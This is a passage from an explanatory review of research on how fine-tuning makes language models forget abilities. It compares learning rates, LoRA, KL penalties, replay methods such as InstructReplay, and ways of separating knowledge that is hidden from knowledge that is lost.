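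A more serious problem is that IFEval, MATH and HumanEval are also the three tests scored generatively, while the leaderboard scores the other four by likelihood. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of when an ability was learned from the effect of how it was scored.

### An earlier case in Chinese

Outside these tests, Li and Lee (2024), in *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*, trained Llama-2-7b-chat, an older Meta assistant, on a billion tokens of Traditional Chinese text. They compared the resulting model with the original assistant and the base model.

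Given a Chinese prompt, the base model replied in Chinese 79% of the time and the assistant 1% of the time. After extra training on Chinese text, the assistant did so 84% of the time. This could be a complete reversion to the base model's behaviour, but such training would encourage Chinese replies anyway.

Repetition is a better test, since an ordinary collection of text should not teach a model to repeat itself. Li and Lee measured the share of four-token sequences in the prompt and reply that duplicated others. With Chinese prompts, the share was 80% for the base model, 10% for the assistant and 55% for the assistant after further training. Further training therefore restored about two-thirds of the repetition that post-training had removed.

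With English prompts, though, repetition rose only from 8% to 14%, compared with 84% in the base model. The same model had reverted a long way in the other language, so which base model behaviour returned depended on what the new training text resembled.

Scores on knowledge and reasoning tests changed little. MMLU rose from 46.6 to 49.1, while HellaSwag and ARC, which test everyday and scientific reasoning, each fell by less than two points. Li and Lee marked all these tests by likelihood, so the same difficulty with marking applies. But the changes in repetition and reply language are visible in the text itself, so they cannot come from a program failing to find an answer.

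### Smaller steps do less damage

In their main runs, Padmanabhan and colleagues used learning rates chosen for the new material. In a second comparison, they tried ten rates and kept the run that learned the most among those that lost no more than about five points on each of IFEval, MATH and HumanEval. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, using facts about 200 invented authors. The table combines the two comparisons.

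| Study and model | New-task score at start | Rate chosen for learning: new task | IFEval change | Gentler rate: new task | IFEval change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padmanabhan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 15.5 | 40.9 | −14.9 | 36.3 | −4.0 |
| Padmanabhan and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20.1 | 35.1 | −17.1 | 33.9 | −3.2 |
| Prashant and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 53.5 | 83.5 | −9.4 | 65.8 | +3.1 |
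| Prashant and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 52.8 | 83.3 | −21.7 | 69.5 | −6.2 |

A lower learning rate removed most of the IFEval loss in every row. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it also cut the MATH loss from 25.4 points to 4.6. The results in the first two rows slightly overstate the method's benefit, because the team used the general tests to choose the run.

The amount of new learning lost varies much more. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept 82% of its improvement on the news questions, while Qwen3-4B kept only 41% of its improvement on the invented authors.

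Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, reported that a lower learning rate preserved more general ability with little loss on the trained task. They trained three small models on about 10,000 medical calculations with written solutions. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, the models averaged 56% on new calculations and 38% on general tests of instruction following, mathematics and code. At 1 × 10⁻⁶, they averaged 53% and 69%. Lin and colleagues argued that much of the severe forgetting in earlier studies came from learning rates that were too high.

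Studies probably differ on whether small training steps limit learning because their models had to learn different things. Lin and colleagues found that their models already gave high probabilities to most tokens in the medical solutions. Only a few tokens were hard to predict, such as the value of an unfamiliar conversion factor. An invented author's biography consists largely of names and facts that no model could predict, and small steps may not be enough to learn them.

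Their theory makes hard tokens central. They treat training as a series of small shifts from the model's current predictions towards the new data, with λ as the size of each shift. For a fixed improvement Δ on the new data, they prove that the damage to general prediction is at most

k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ,

where k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and data. Smaller steps shrink the second term. The first remains however small the steps are, which fits their finding that a low rate did not always prevent forgetting. A second result concerns the largest step that keeps damage within a chosen limit. It is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the number of hard tokens per example. If a written solution had 16 hard tokens and a bare label had one, the label would allow steps four times as large. These are upper limits on damage, so they show why small steps are safer without predicting how much a given model will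 forget.

Prashant and colleagues tied the step size, η, to the difficulty of the training material. They proved that the damage from one step is at most about C × η × √L, where C is a constant and L is the current training loss, so they made η proportional to 1/√L. When the loss is 4, the step size is half what it would be at a loss of 1. Training therefore takes small steps while the material is unfamiliar and larger ones later.

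With this schedule, Qwen3-4B reached 83.3% on the invented authors, matching ordinary fine-tuning, and its IFEval score rose by half a point. Llama-3-8B reached 84.3% with no change on IFEval. So two models trained from the same parent can learn the same facts equally well and still differ by more than 20 points in instruction following.

### Knowledge scores can fall too

The clearest exception to the pattern that models lose more of what they learned late in training than of what they learned early also comes from Prashant and colleagues' results. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 9.4 points on IFEval, a test of instruction following, but by 19.6 on MMLU, a test of knowledge that comes mainly from pretraining. Llama-3-8B showed the opposite, losing 21.7 points on IFEval and 3.6 on MMLU.

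The adaptive schedule reduced Qwen3-4B's drop in MMLU score to 0.8 points, and the model learned the new facts just as well. Learning them evidently did not require forgetting the old ones. A badly chosen learning rate can damage a model broadly, in which case abilities learned earlier are little safer than those learned later.

*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports smaller falls, which vary by subject, after supervised fine-tuning on LIMO, a small set of worked mathematics solutions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro performance fell by 9.8% in engineering, 6.4% in chemistry and 5.2% in physics. Llama3-8B-Instruct's fell by 12.0% in engineering but only 0.3% in history and 0.4% in biology. Performance fell most in subjects that need calculation, which an average over all of MMLU-Pro would hide. This pattern suggests that part of a "knowledge" score depends on skill in working out answers.

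Fine-tuning often damages some of a model's abilities. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) covers 14 combinations of model and fine-tuning task, and in 13 of them at least one benchmark score collapsed. Which score collapses depends partly on the training data. Models may learn mathematics late, but training on it can still improve it. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning raised mathematical correctness from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model stopped following the required answer format. Across the paper's experiments, general scores fell by an average of 33.2 points.

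### LoRA and penalties for changing too much

LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small correction, which lets a developer limit how much training changes the model. Trained on the news passages with LoRA, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 4.8 points on IFEval and 6.3 on MATH, compared with 14.9 and 25.4 under full fine-tuning. However, its news score was also lower, at 35.6 instead of 40.9. Full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate gave nearly the same result, with losses of 4.0 and 4.6 points and a news score of 36.3.

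This suggests LoRA may protect a model mostly by teaching it less. The team used the same learning rate for LoRA as for full fine-tuning, though LoRA can need a higher one. Li and Lee tried two learning rates. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, the LoRA model replied to Chinese prompts in Chinese 29% of the time, and its repetition stayed fairly low at 24%. At 3 × 10⁻⁴, it replied in Chinese 91% of the time, but its repetition was 62%, worse than with full training at the lower rate.

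At the other extreme, Lin and colleagues' LoRA models averaged only 18% to 27% on the medical calculations, so any protection came with little learning. When Prashant and colleagues tuned LoRA for the new task, it learned nearly as much as full fine-tuning, but Qwen3-4B lost 9.1 points on IFEval, compared with 9.4 under full fine-tuning. LoRA halved the MMLU loss and reduced Llama-3-8B's IFEval loss by six points. It therefore gives some protection beyond the effect of slower learning, but a child model labelled as LoRA may still have lost some of its parent's abilities.

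*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a sharper difference in mathematics training on Qwen3-14B. Full fine-tuning with reinforcement learning cut accuracy on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, from 46% to 22%, while a LoRA run stayed at 47%.

Another approach adds a penalty to the training loss when the model's predictions drift from those it made at the start. Drift is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two sets of probabilities P and Q over the next token, this is the sum of P × log(P/Q), which is zero when they agree. Padmanabhan and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.1, which they considered fairly strong. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the penalty reduced the drop in MATH score from 13.4 points to 1.1, but it also lowered the score on the news questions by seven points. It barely helped Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose scores still fell by 22 points on MATH and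 11 on IFEval.

One reason may be that the penalty measures drift on the training documents, while the damage appears on quite different prompts. Across the team's training methods, more drift on the news passages was associated with more forgetting, but on the biomedical documents it was often associated with less. Each of these correlations is based on six runs. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a clearer link for a method that learns a task only by setting selected weights to zero. Drift stayed very low, and scores on earlier abilities stayed within a point of where they started.

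### Learning from the model's own predictions

Padmanabhan and colleagues propose Distillation via Split Contexts (DiSC), which replaces the main training objective rather than adding a penalty to it. DiSC starts with two copies of the post-trained model, a teacher that stays frozen and a student that is trained.

Suppose a passage reports that a football club has a new owner, and its next sentence begins "She plans to move the team to". The teacher receives the whole passage up to that point and assigns probabilities to the next word. The student receives only the new sentence. Training adjusts the student to reduce the KL divergence between its probabilities and the teacher's. To match the teacher, the student has to store the missing context in its weights. The training repeated this for five sentences in each document.

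Ordinary training treats the next word in the document as the only right answer, even where several would do. DiSC instead trains the model to match what the starting model would predict if it were given the context. Where the context makes no difference, the predictions of the model being trained already match that target, so there is almost nothing to change.

Under the same five-point limit on damage, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 44.2 on the news questions after DiSC and 36.3 after ordinary fine-tuning. The two methods did similar damage at these settings. IFEval fell by 3.0 points with DiSC and 4.0 with ordinary fine-tuning, while MATH fell by 5.5 and 4.6 points respectively. In another comparison, at the highest of five rates, DiSC lost less on IFEval (8.4 points, against 14.9 for ordinary fine-tuning) and still learned more news.

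DiSC uses the same documents as ordinary fine-tuning, so training on text that resembles pretraining data does not by itself push a model back towards its base model. Rewriting the documents in the model's own words does not prevent the damage either. When each model rephrased the passages and was then trained on the result with the ordinary objective, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 17 points on IFEval and 22 on MATH. Qwen3-8B fell to 49.9 on IFEval, below its base model's 62.0. The training target seems to matter more than the style of the text.

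### Does pretraining pull the model back?

Before these experiments, Ji, Wang and colleagues had proposed in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) that models revert because of elasticity, the tendency to keep the patterns of a larger training set and give up those of a smaller one. Pretraining uses far more data than post-training, so further training should mostly undo post-training.

Their argument treats a language model as a compressor, because text that a model predicts well can be stored in fewer bits. A model of limited size that must compress several datasets together does best overall by favouring the largest. Training on new data then worsens the fit to each older dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining set is 1,000 times larger than the post-training set, the fit to the post-training set worsens about 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining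 set. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

Ji and colleagues also report that larger models, and models with more pretraining data, revert more readily. But the theory assumes that a model fits all its data at once, weighting each dataset by its size, whereas real training happens in stages. Qwen2.5's post-training used far less data than its pretraining, yet it raised the model's IFEval score by 24 points. Later data clearly have more influence than their quantity alone would give them. Dataset size also cannot explain why training on the same 5,000 passages lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's IFEval score by 15 points at one learning rate and 4 at another.

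A simpler explanation is that post-training makes a fairly small change to the weights, and further training disrupts that change by moving the weights in a new direction. Abilities learned late in training depend on the change, so when it is disrupted the model reverts to behaviour that pretraining established more firmly. If so, the model's scores would approach the base model's without its weights moving back towards the base model's, and no pull from pretraining would be needed to explain the result.

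*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) gives some evidence for this account. It describes models that researchers had edited, changing their weights in a known direction to alter their behaviour. Fine-tuning often brought the old behaviour back, but the update was nearly at right angles to the one that would have reversed the edit, so other changes in the network must have restored the behaviour.

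The effect of timing is harder to test, because abilities learned late in training usually also differ in kind from those learned early. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) varies timing directly by mixing post-training data into pretraining. Its mathematical model implies that post-training can only reuse existing features, so a model without suitable features has to distort those used for other tasks. In the experiments, models with early exposure lost less of their ability to predict general web text during post-training. This supports the idea that when a model is first trained on some data affects how much its existing abilities are disrupted by later training.

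A model can also retain effects of earlier training after its score has returned to its old level. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on one dataset and then in the opposite direction until their behaviour scored the same as the original model's. The models still gave the first dataset a higher probability than the original model did, and the difference was generally larger when the first training had lasted longer.

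## Whether instruction following is lost or only not shown

A fine-tuned model with a low IFEval score may have lost the ability to follow instructions, or it may still have the ability but no longer use it by default. If the ability is only unused, a better prompt can bring it back. Otherwise, a developer has to train the model to follow instructions again.

In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Qwen3-8B acknowledged when a query was not about food 99.6% of the time before it was trained on nutrition, but only 10.7% of the time afterwards. The model probably still knew what food is but had learned to treat every query as a nutrition query.

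### How short answers spread to other tasks

The most detailed evidence comes from Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*. They taught new facts to three small assistants, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini-instruct, using two sets of 9,600 question–answer pairs. One set came from energy and engineering documents, and the other from biomedical articles that appeared after the models' release. They trained each model on each set separately and compared the six fine-tuned models with the originals. The table gives the averages.

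| Test | Marking | Change in score (points) | Median answer before (words) | Median answer after (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Generated | −44.9 | 190 | 20 |
| BBH | Generated | −36.0 | 122 | 54 |
| HumanEval+ (HumanEval with extra checks) | Generated | −30.5 | 46 | 23 |
| MATH-500 | Generated | −28.0 | 242 | 42 |
| MMLU | Likelihood | −0.4 | – | – |

The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the original models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340. Fine-tuning on such short answers makes the model more likely to state the fact immediately after each question and then stop.

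Nothing in the training data limits this habit to biomedicine or engineering. The model uses the same weights and chat format for every prompt, so the habit spreads to requests for letters, proofs and programs. A one-sentence letter cannot contain the three titled sections a prompt might ask for. A solution to a mathematics problem loses the intermediate steps that led the model to the right result, and a marking program may not find a final answer in the required form. MMLU scored by likelihood requires no written answer, so the habit hardly affects it.

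The biomedical answers were shorter than the engineering ones (about 22 tokens against 37), and scores on the five tests fell more on average after training on them (33 points against 23). But IFEval fell slightly less after the biomedical training (43 points against 46), and the two sets also differ in subject, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of length alone.

### Why length is not the whole explanation

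Shi and colleagues also trained the models with other methods, described below, which shortened the answers to different degrees. Across 60 fine-tuned models, they compared each model's median answer length, relative to the original model's, with its change in score. The rank correlation was 0.77 on IFEval, 0.81 on MATH-500 and 0.84 on BBH, so methods that kept answers long also tended to keep scores high. All 60 models were made from the same three parents and two sets of facts, so there are far fewer than 60 independent cases.

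The IFEval losses are not concentrated in constraints on length, so short answers did not fail only because they had too few words. The next table gives the share of constraints the models obeyed before and after ordinary fine-tuning.

| Type of constraint | Constraints in the test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required opening or closing phrase | 13 | 89.7 | 12.8 |
| Required content, such as a postscript | 12 | 100.0 | 23.6 |
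| Language of the response | 5 | 100.0 | 33.3 |
| Combinations, such as repeating the prompt first | 16 | 72.9 | 10.4 |
| Format, such as sections, lists or JSON | 36 | 89.8 | 35.2 |
| Keywords | 44 | 81.8 | 50.8 |
| Letter case | 23 | 84.1 | 63.8 |
| Length in words, sentences or paragraphs | 32 | 59.4 | 48.4 |
| Punctuation | 14 | 90.5 | 81.0 |

Multiplying each fall by the number of constraints shows that length accounts for only about 5% of the total loss. Compliance with punctuation constraints fell least, perhaps because a model that writes one sentence can easily avoid commas. Some of the largest falls are harder to explain by the shortness of the answers, since even a very short answer can end with a required phrase.

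In one example, the team asked SmolLM3 for a letter, all in lower case, urging a friend to vote. The original model wrote 155 words in lower case. After biomedical training, the model wrote "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." That sentence would be just as short in lower case, so here too the model ignored the instruction as well as shortening the answer.

Shi and colleagues then looked only at questions that the original model had answered correctly, and compared each new answer with the original. On IFEval, answers much shorter or longer than the original failed more often than those of similar length. The failure rate was 70% for answers less than a quarter as long, 20% for those between 0.8 and 1.25 times as long, and 49% for those more than 1.25 times as long.

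The relationship between answer length and failure also differed between models. After ordinary fine-tuning, 27% of BBH answers close to the original length failed. In models trained with the team's own method, 11% of such answers failed, as did 13% of those between a quarter and half the original length. A change in length therefore seems to be partly a cause of failure and partly a sign of how far a model has moved from its parent's way of answering.

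### Replaying the model's own answers

The team's method, InstructReplay, keeps the model close to its parent's way of answering while it learns the new facts. Before training, the original model answers 9,600 general prompts, divided equally among instruction following, academic questions, mathematics, code and translation. Each training step then uses 32 examples of new facts and 32 of these saved answers. The quantity to minimise is

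L(facts) + 0.25 × L(replay).

L(facts) is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. L(replay) is the KL divergence between the original model's next-token probabilities and the current model's, computed at each token of the saved answers.

KL penalties had given mixed results in the experiments on news passages, perhaps because they measured drift on the training documents while the damage appeared elsewhere. Shi and colleagues tested this by changing the text the penalty covered. They also tried replaying answers from the prompt collection instead of the model's own. The table shows averages over the three models and two sets of facts. The general decline is the mean fall over the five tests, counting any rise as zero.

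| What the model has to stay close to | IFEval change | IFEval answer length (original = 1) | General decline | Gain on new facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary fine-tuning) | −44.9 | 0.11 | 28.1 | 15.2 |
| Its original predictions on the new-fact answers | −43.3 | 0.19 | 20.6 | 14.0 |
| Its original predictions on text it wrote without a prompt | −14.2 | 0.62 | 9.2 | 15.6 |
| The collection's answers to general prompts | −7.4 | 0.74 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
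| The wording of its own answers to general prompts | −4.0 | 0.82 | 3.1 | 15.0 |
| Its original predictions on its own answers (InstructReplay) | −2.6 | 0.85 | 2.4 | 15.5 |

The penalty on the new-fact answers barely helped IFEval scores, perhaps partly because it covered only about a tenth as many tokens as the later methods. Unprompted text is a fairer comparison with InstructReplay because both used the same number of tokens. IFEval still fell by 14 points with unprompted text, but by fewer than 3 with InstructReplay. The penalty seems to preserve assistant behavior better when it applies to text where the model is acting as an assistant.

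It also matters who wrote the replayed answers. Replaying the collection's answers led to a general decline of 7.5 points, compared with 3.1 for copying the model's own wording on the same prompts. The models that replayed the collection's answers kept their original answer length on MATH-500 but still lost 4.3 points there, which is further evidence that length alone doesn't preserve accuracy. The last two rows of the table are too close to rank.

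These results come from three models of about 3 to 4 billion weights and a short training run. The replayed prompts also resemble the tests, since both cover instruction following, mathematics and code. Shi and colleagues did not test abilities that the replayed prompts did not cover, such as safe behaviour or the use of long documents.

The gain on new facts stayed between 14.0 and 15.7 points throughout, so the model could learn them while still following instructions. But replay prevents the loss by having the model practise its old behaviour throughout training, which would work whether ordinary fine-tuning erases that behaviour or only hides it. We therefore can't tell from replay's success which of the two happens.

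### How much of the contrast comes from marking

Part of the difference between the IFEval and MMLU results comes from how the tests were scored, since only IFEval required written answers. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for the common view that instruction following changes and knowledge survives.

The other written tests show how large that part could be. MATH-500 and BBH mainly test reasoning, and scores on them fell by 28 and 36 points. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost only 1.4 points on BBH in the experiments on news passages, which scored BBH by likelihood. Scores on the same test can therefore fall sharply in one study and barely change in another, but the models and training data also differ, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of marking.

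BBH also allows a rough estimate of how much of the loss comes from answers the marking program could not read. The table pools the answers from all six comparisons.

| BBH answers | Right | Wrong | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 1,154 | 370 | 96 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 571 | 328 | 721 |

The share of unreadable answers rose from 6% to 45%, and accuracy among the readable ones fell from 76% to 64%. If the unreadable answers were right as often as the readable ones, the real fall would be about 12 points, a third of the 36 measured. The unreadable answers may have been right more or less often than that. Even so, the fall among readable answers suggests that formatting is not the only problem. The models also wrote out less of their working, which can itself lead to wrong answers.

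Likelihood scoring also has problems. When SmolLM3 replayed the collection's answers, its likelihood-scored MMLU fell by 18 points in one domain and 12 in the other. Many of those answers began with an empty block meant for reasoning, and SmolLM3 had learned to begin its answers the same way. Shi and colleagues removed the blocks and trained again, but MMLU stayed well below its original level, and they could not explain the rest of the loss. The style of the training data can therefore coincide with a lower "knowledge" score even when the model doesn't write anything. Their version of MMLU also had only 285 questions, too few to rule out a real loss of two or three points after ordinary fine-tuning.

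Scores on other choice tests fell further. After ordinary fine-tuning on data about invented authors, Prashant and colleagues' Qwen3-4B model lost 13.9 points on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which offers true answers alongside common misconceptions. It lost 9.8 points on HaluEval, where it had to pick the false one of two responses. Neither task calls for a long answer, so a tendency to answer briefly cannot easily explain these losses. With the adaptive learning rate, the model lost only 2.6 points on TruthfulQA and gained 3.3 on HaluEval.

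Scoring the same fine-tuned models on the same questions in both formats, with written answers added for MMLU and likelihood scoring added for BBH, would directly separate ability from the effect of the scoring method. If written MMLU scores fell as far as written BBH scores, the usual contrast between knowledge and instruction following would largely disappear.

### Competence, willingness and execution

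*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026), a broader study, tries to separate these possibilities by sorting 28 benchmarks into three groups. "Can" covers latent competence, meaning what a model can do when prompted ideally. "Will" covers what it does by default, such as whether it attempts a task and how fully it answers. "How" covers execution, including instruction following, output format and consistency over several turns of conversation.

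They trained seven assistants from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 4 to 80 billion weights, on legal or medical data. Supervised fine-tuning used 60,000 examples, about half from the domain and half general. The table shows the results for legal data, averaged within each family. Each figure is the change as a percentage of the original score, so a fall from 80 to 72 is −10%.

| Change after supervised fine-tuning | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
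|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of formatting, such as bullets and tables | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |
| Coverage of the relevant information | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Instruction following | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |

Gemma's answers shrank even more than Llama's and left out more information, yet its instruction following barely fell. Answers can therefore become much shorter without much loss of instruction following. Gemma may have kept this ability because this training set included general instructions as well as domain material, whereas Shi and colleagues trained only on brief factual answers.

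General data do not reliably protect instruction following, though. When Thede and colleagues replaced the legal mixture with a general one of the same size, instruction following got slightly worse and adherence to output formats improved. This fits Shi and colleagues' finding that replaying someone else's answers to general prompts protected a model less well than replaying its own.

The models' willingness to comply changed more than their instruction following did. On tasks that left out necessary information, Gemma's compliance rate fell by 54.9% and Llama's by 17.5%, because the models refused more often. Whether this is damage depends on how the model is used, since refusing to guess may be better than inventing an answer. Thede and colleagues caution that some of these changes are trade-offs.

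Latent competence also fell. The combined score for knowledge and skills dropped by 4.3% in Llama and 11.3% in Gemma, mainly because of lower scores in mathematics and code, while Qwen stayed stable. Llama's reasoning score fell by 8.2%, and its solutions contained 13.6% fewer steps. Performance in languages other than English fell most, by up to 29.4% in Llama, and Qwen also did badly in these languages. Understanding of supplied text and avoidance of unsupported claims declined only slightly in all three families.

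A few standard tests can miss such a change. After training on legal data, the largest Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge, and 0.7% higher on IFEval, which tests instruction following, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%.

The "can" group measures hidden ability imperfectly. Its definition refers to ideal prompting, but the scores come from a fixed set of prompts, and several of the tests require written solutions or code. A model that had become terse or changed its format could lose points without losing competence. This is a real possibility for the reasoning score, because the number of reasoning steps fell.

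Later training often reversed the losses. After Thede and colleagues applied direct preference optimisation to the fine-tuned Llama models, the drop in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and coverage rose above its original level. This recovery is consistent with the ability having survived, but it is weak evidence for that, because the preference data contained 126,000 examples, easily enough to teach the behaviour again.

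### Three accounts of the loss

*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) proposes that fine-tuning changes which task a model infers from a prompt. After fine-tuning on thousands of factual questions, a model may treat a request for a letter as another factual question. If so, a prompt that looks less like the fine-tuning data should bring the old behaviour back.

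Jiang and colleagues (2024) suggested that the model still forms an internal representation of the instruction, but new patterns from fine-tuning mask it. If so, restoring that representation inside the network should bring the behaviour back. The third account is that fine-tuning destroys the ability, so neither a new prompt nor a small intervention would help.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites two findings that give some direct evidence of recovery. Kotha and colleagues found that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities, and in another study, brief training on a few old examples undid forgetting. These are better tests than replay because the intervention comes after the loss and is too small to teach the whole ability.

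Results are harder to interpret when a method repairs a model with its parent's weights. *Spectral Unforgetting*, for example, aims to recover damaged abilities from the original and fine-tuned weights, without further training. A successful repair would not show that the fine-tuned model had kept an ability, because the ability could have come from the original weights.

### Where instruction following sits in the network

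The masking account would be easier to test if researchers knew which parts of a network carry an instruction. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP, a small neural network whose units are called neurons.

*Weight Patching* (2026) traces instruction following to a sparse set of MLP neurons. Neurons in earlier layers carry the instruction, attention heads in the middle layers route it, and later neurons turn it into particular words. If instruction following depends on so few components, a modest change to any of them might stop an instruction from reaching the output while leaving it intact earlier in the network.

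*SAIF* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a layer's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Strengthening features from the last layer made a model follow an instruction, but strengthening features from earlier layers produced repetitive text unrelated to the instruction. The instruction may take a usable form only late in the network, or crude changes to early layers may disturb too much else.

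The same work found that moving an instruction from before the content to after it raised strict accuracy from 14% to 23%, with no change to the model's weights. A score from one prompt therefore underestimates what a model can do with a better one.

*Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) looks for the depth at which a model stops reading an instruction and starts carrying it out. It replaces the instruction with a different one partway through the layers. The replacement can determine the answer only if the model has not yet read the original.

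These studies locate instruction following in models that already have it. To test the masking account, someone would have to make the same measurements in a parent model and its fine-tuned child, and check whether the early neurons still respond to an instruction that the child does not follow.

### How training can hide facts and then erase them

Palit and colleagues show that training a model on new facts can make its stored knowledge inaccessible. They trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on biographies of invented people in two groups, A and B. They then trained it on new people whose biographies overlapped only with group B's. Its recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered even though those facts never reappeared in training, and then declined for good.

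To explain this, they built a simpler model in which each fact has a key, the vector that represents its subject. The key for fact i is

kᵢ = √α × μ + √(1 − α) × eᵢ.

The vector μ is common to all facts, eᵢ is specific to one of them, and α sets how much they share. The specific parts point in nearly unrelated directions, so the overlap between any two keys is about α. Learning a new fact moves the internal state for an old fact in proportion to that overlap. Over all the new facts, the old state changes at a rate of about

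−α × (average error on the new facts).

In this experiment, the new answers all lay in the half of the vocabulary that group B used, so their errors added up and pushed the output for every old fact towards that half. If the new answers had been spread over the whole vocabulary, the errors would mostly have cancelled. Group A's answers lay in the other half, so answers from group B's half outranked them. But for most of group A's facts, the correct answer still ranked first among the answers in group A's half, so the information was still there.

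Recovery comes from normalisation, which rescales each internal state to a fixed length. As the common shift grows, the part of the state that identifies a particular fact shrinks. Once the model has learned the new facts, distinguishing them requires those parts, so further training reduces the shift and group A becomes readable again. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause the lasting loss.

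Removing the shared part of the change restored almost all of group A in the simple model. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update also brought back old facts. This method uses the original weights, but it leaves most of the fine-tuning in place. If the rest of the update had erased the facts, removing one direction could not have recovered them.

Palit and colleagues studied facts rather than instructions, but short training answers might act in the same way. Nearly every example pushes the start of an answer towards a brief factual statement, so the errors push the model in the same direction and could shift its behaviour on all prompts at once. That would explain how a few hundred training steps can undo so much. It would also mean that knowledge and instruction following can both be hidden, and that whether a test shows the loss of one and not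 the other depends on which kinds of answer the shift makes more likely.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured how long hidden abilities last. They trained a transformer on an artificial grammar in which each symbol has, for example, six interchangeable expansions, then fine-tuned it on text that used only three of them. At first, about half of the expansions the model wrote were ones left out of the fine-tuning text, but that share soon fell to nearly zero.

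However, the model could still interpret the deleted expansions. When one appeared in the input, the model had almost the same internal state as for a permitted equivalent and predicted the continuation nearly as well as possible. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training. The team saw a similar separation in a model they trained on bilingual text and then fine-tuned on one language.

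The two changes also depend differently on the learning rate η. The number of steps needed to suppress a behaviour was proportional to 1/η, while the number needed to erode the representation behind it was proportional to 1/η². This is the difference between steady movement in one direction and a random walk. After n steps, steady movement covers a distance of about η × n, while a random walk covers only about η × √n because its steps partly cancel. The number of steps needed to cover a fixed distance is therefore proportional to 1/η for steady movement and 1/η² for a random walk.

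If suppression takes 1,000 steps and erosion takes 100,000 at some learning rate, then at a tenth of that rate they would take 10,000 and 10 million, so the gap grows from a factor of 100 to a factor of 1,000. A developer who trains at a low rate and stops once the new behaviour appears is therefore less likely to erase the old ability. If real assistants behave like the grammar model, a brief fine-tune on a few thousand examples would mostly hide the parent's abilities, while long continued pretraining at a high rate could destroy them.

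## What stable knowledge scores hide: comparing models question by question

The models that Shi and colleagues fine-tuned lost 45 points on IFEval but only 0.4 on MMLU, which the researchers scored by likelihood. The MMLU average could stay that steady even if the models lost many facts, as long as they gained about as many others. Such losses matter to anyone who relies on particular facts, since learning one drug's side effects does not make up for forgetting another's.

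*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) separated losses from gains in nearly 30 pairs of models. Each pair was a model before and after one stage of training, and both versions answered the same questions. The questions came from 12 public tests, including MMLU, BBH, GPQA and MuSR, and covered almost 100 subjects.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

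Here, forgetting (F) is the share of all questions whose answers changed from right to wrong, and backward transfer (BT) is the share whose answers changed from wrong to right.

The tests are multiple-choice, so some correct answers are lucky guesses. If a model guesses correctly before training and wrongly after it, the question counts as forgotten even though the model never knew the answer. On yes-or-no questions, two models that only guess would show 25% forgetting and 25% backward transfer.

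To estimate this effect, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among k options. Random picks are wrong k − 1 times for every time they are right. If accuracy is a, the share of wrong answers is 1 − a, so the share of lucky answers is

x = (1 − a) / (k − 1).

For a question to look forgotten by chance, the model must guess it correctly before training and get it wrong afterwards. If the two events are independent, this happens on a share of questions equal to

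F(chance) = (1 − a(before)) × (1 − a(after)) / (k − 1).

Corrected forgetting is F minus this amount, or zero if the result would be negative. Swapping "before" and "after" leaves the product unchanged, so the correction for backward transfer is the same.

Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions. It gets 80 right before training and 70 after, having lost 18 correct answers and gained 8. Before training, about 20/3 = 6.7 of its correct answers were lucky guesses. After training, 30% of its answers are wrong, so the expected number of chance losses is 6.7 × 0.30 = 2. Subtracting 2 from both the losses and the gains gives corrected forgetting of 16% and corrected backward transfer of 6%, and the difference is still 10 points. Without the lucky guesses, the model's initial score is 80 − 6.7 = 73.3%. This is the most it could have forgotten, and corrected forgetting is about 22% of it.

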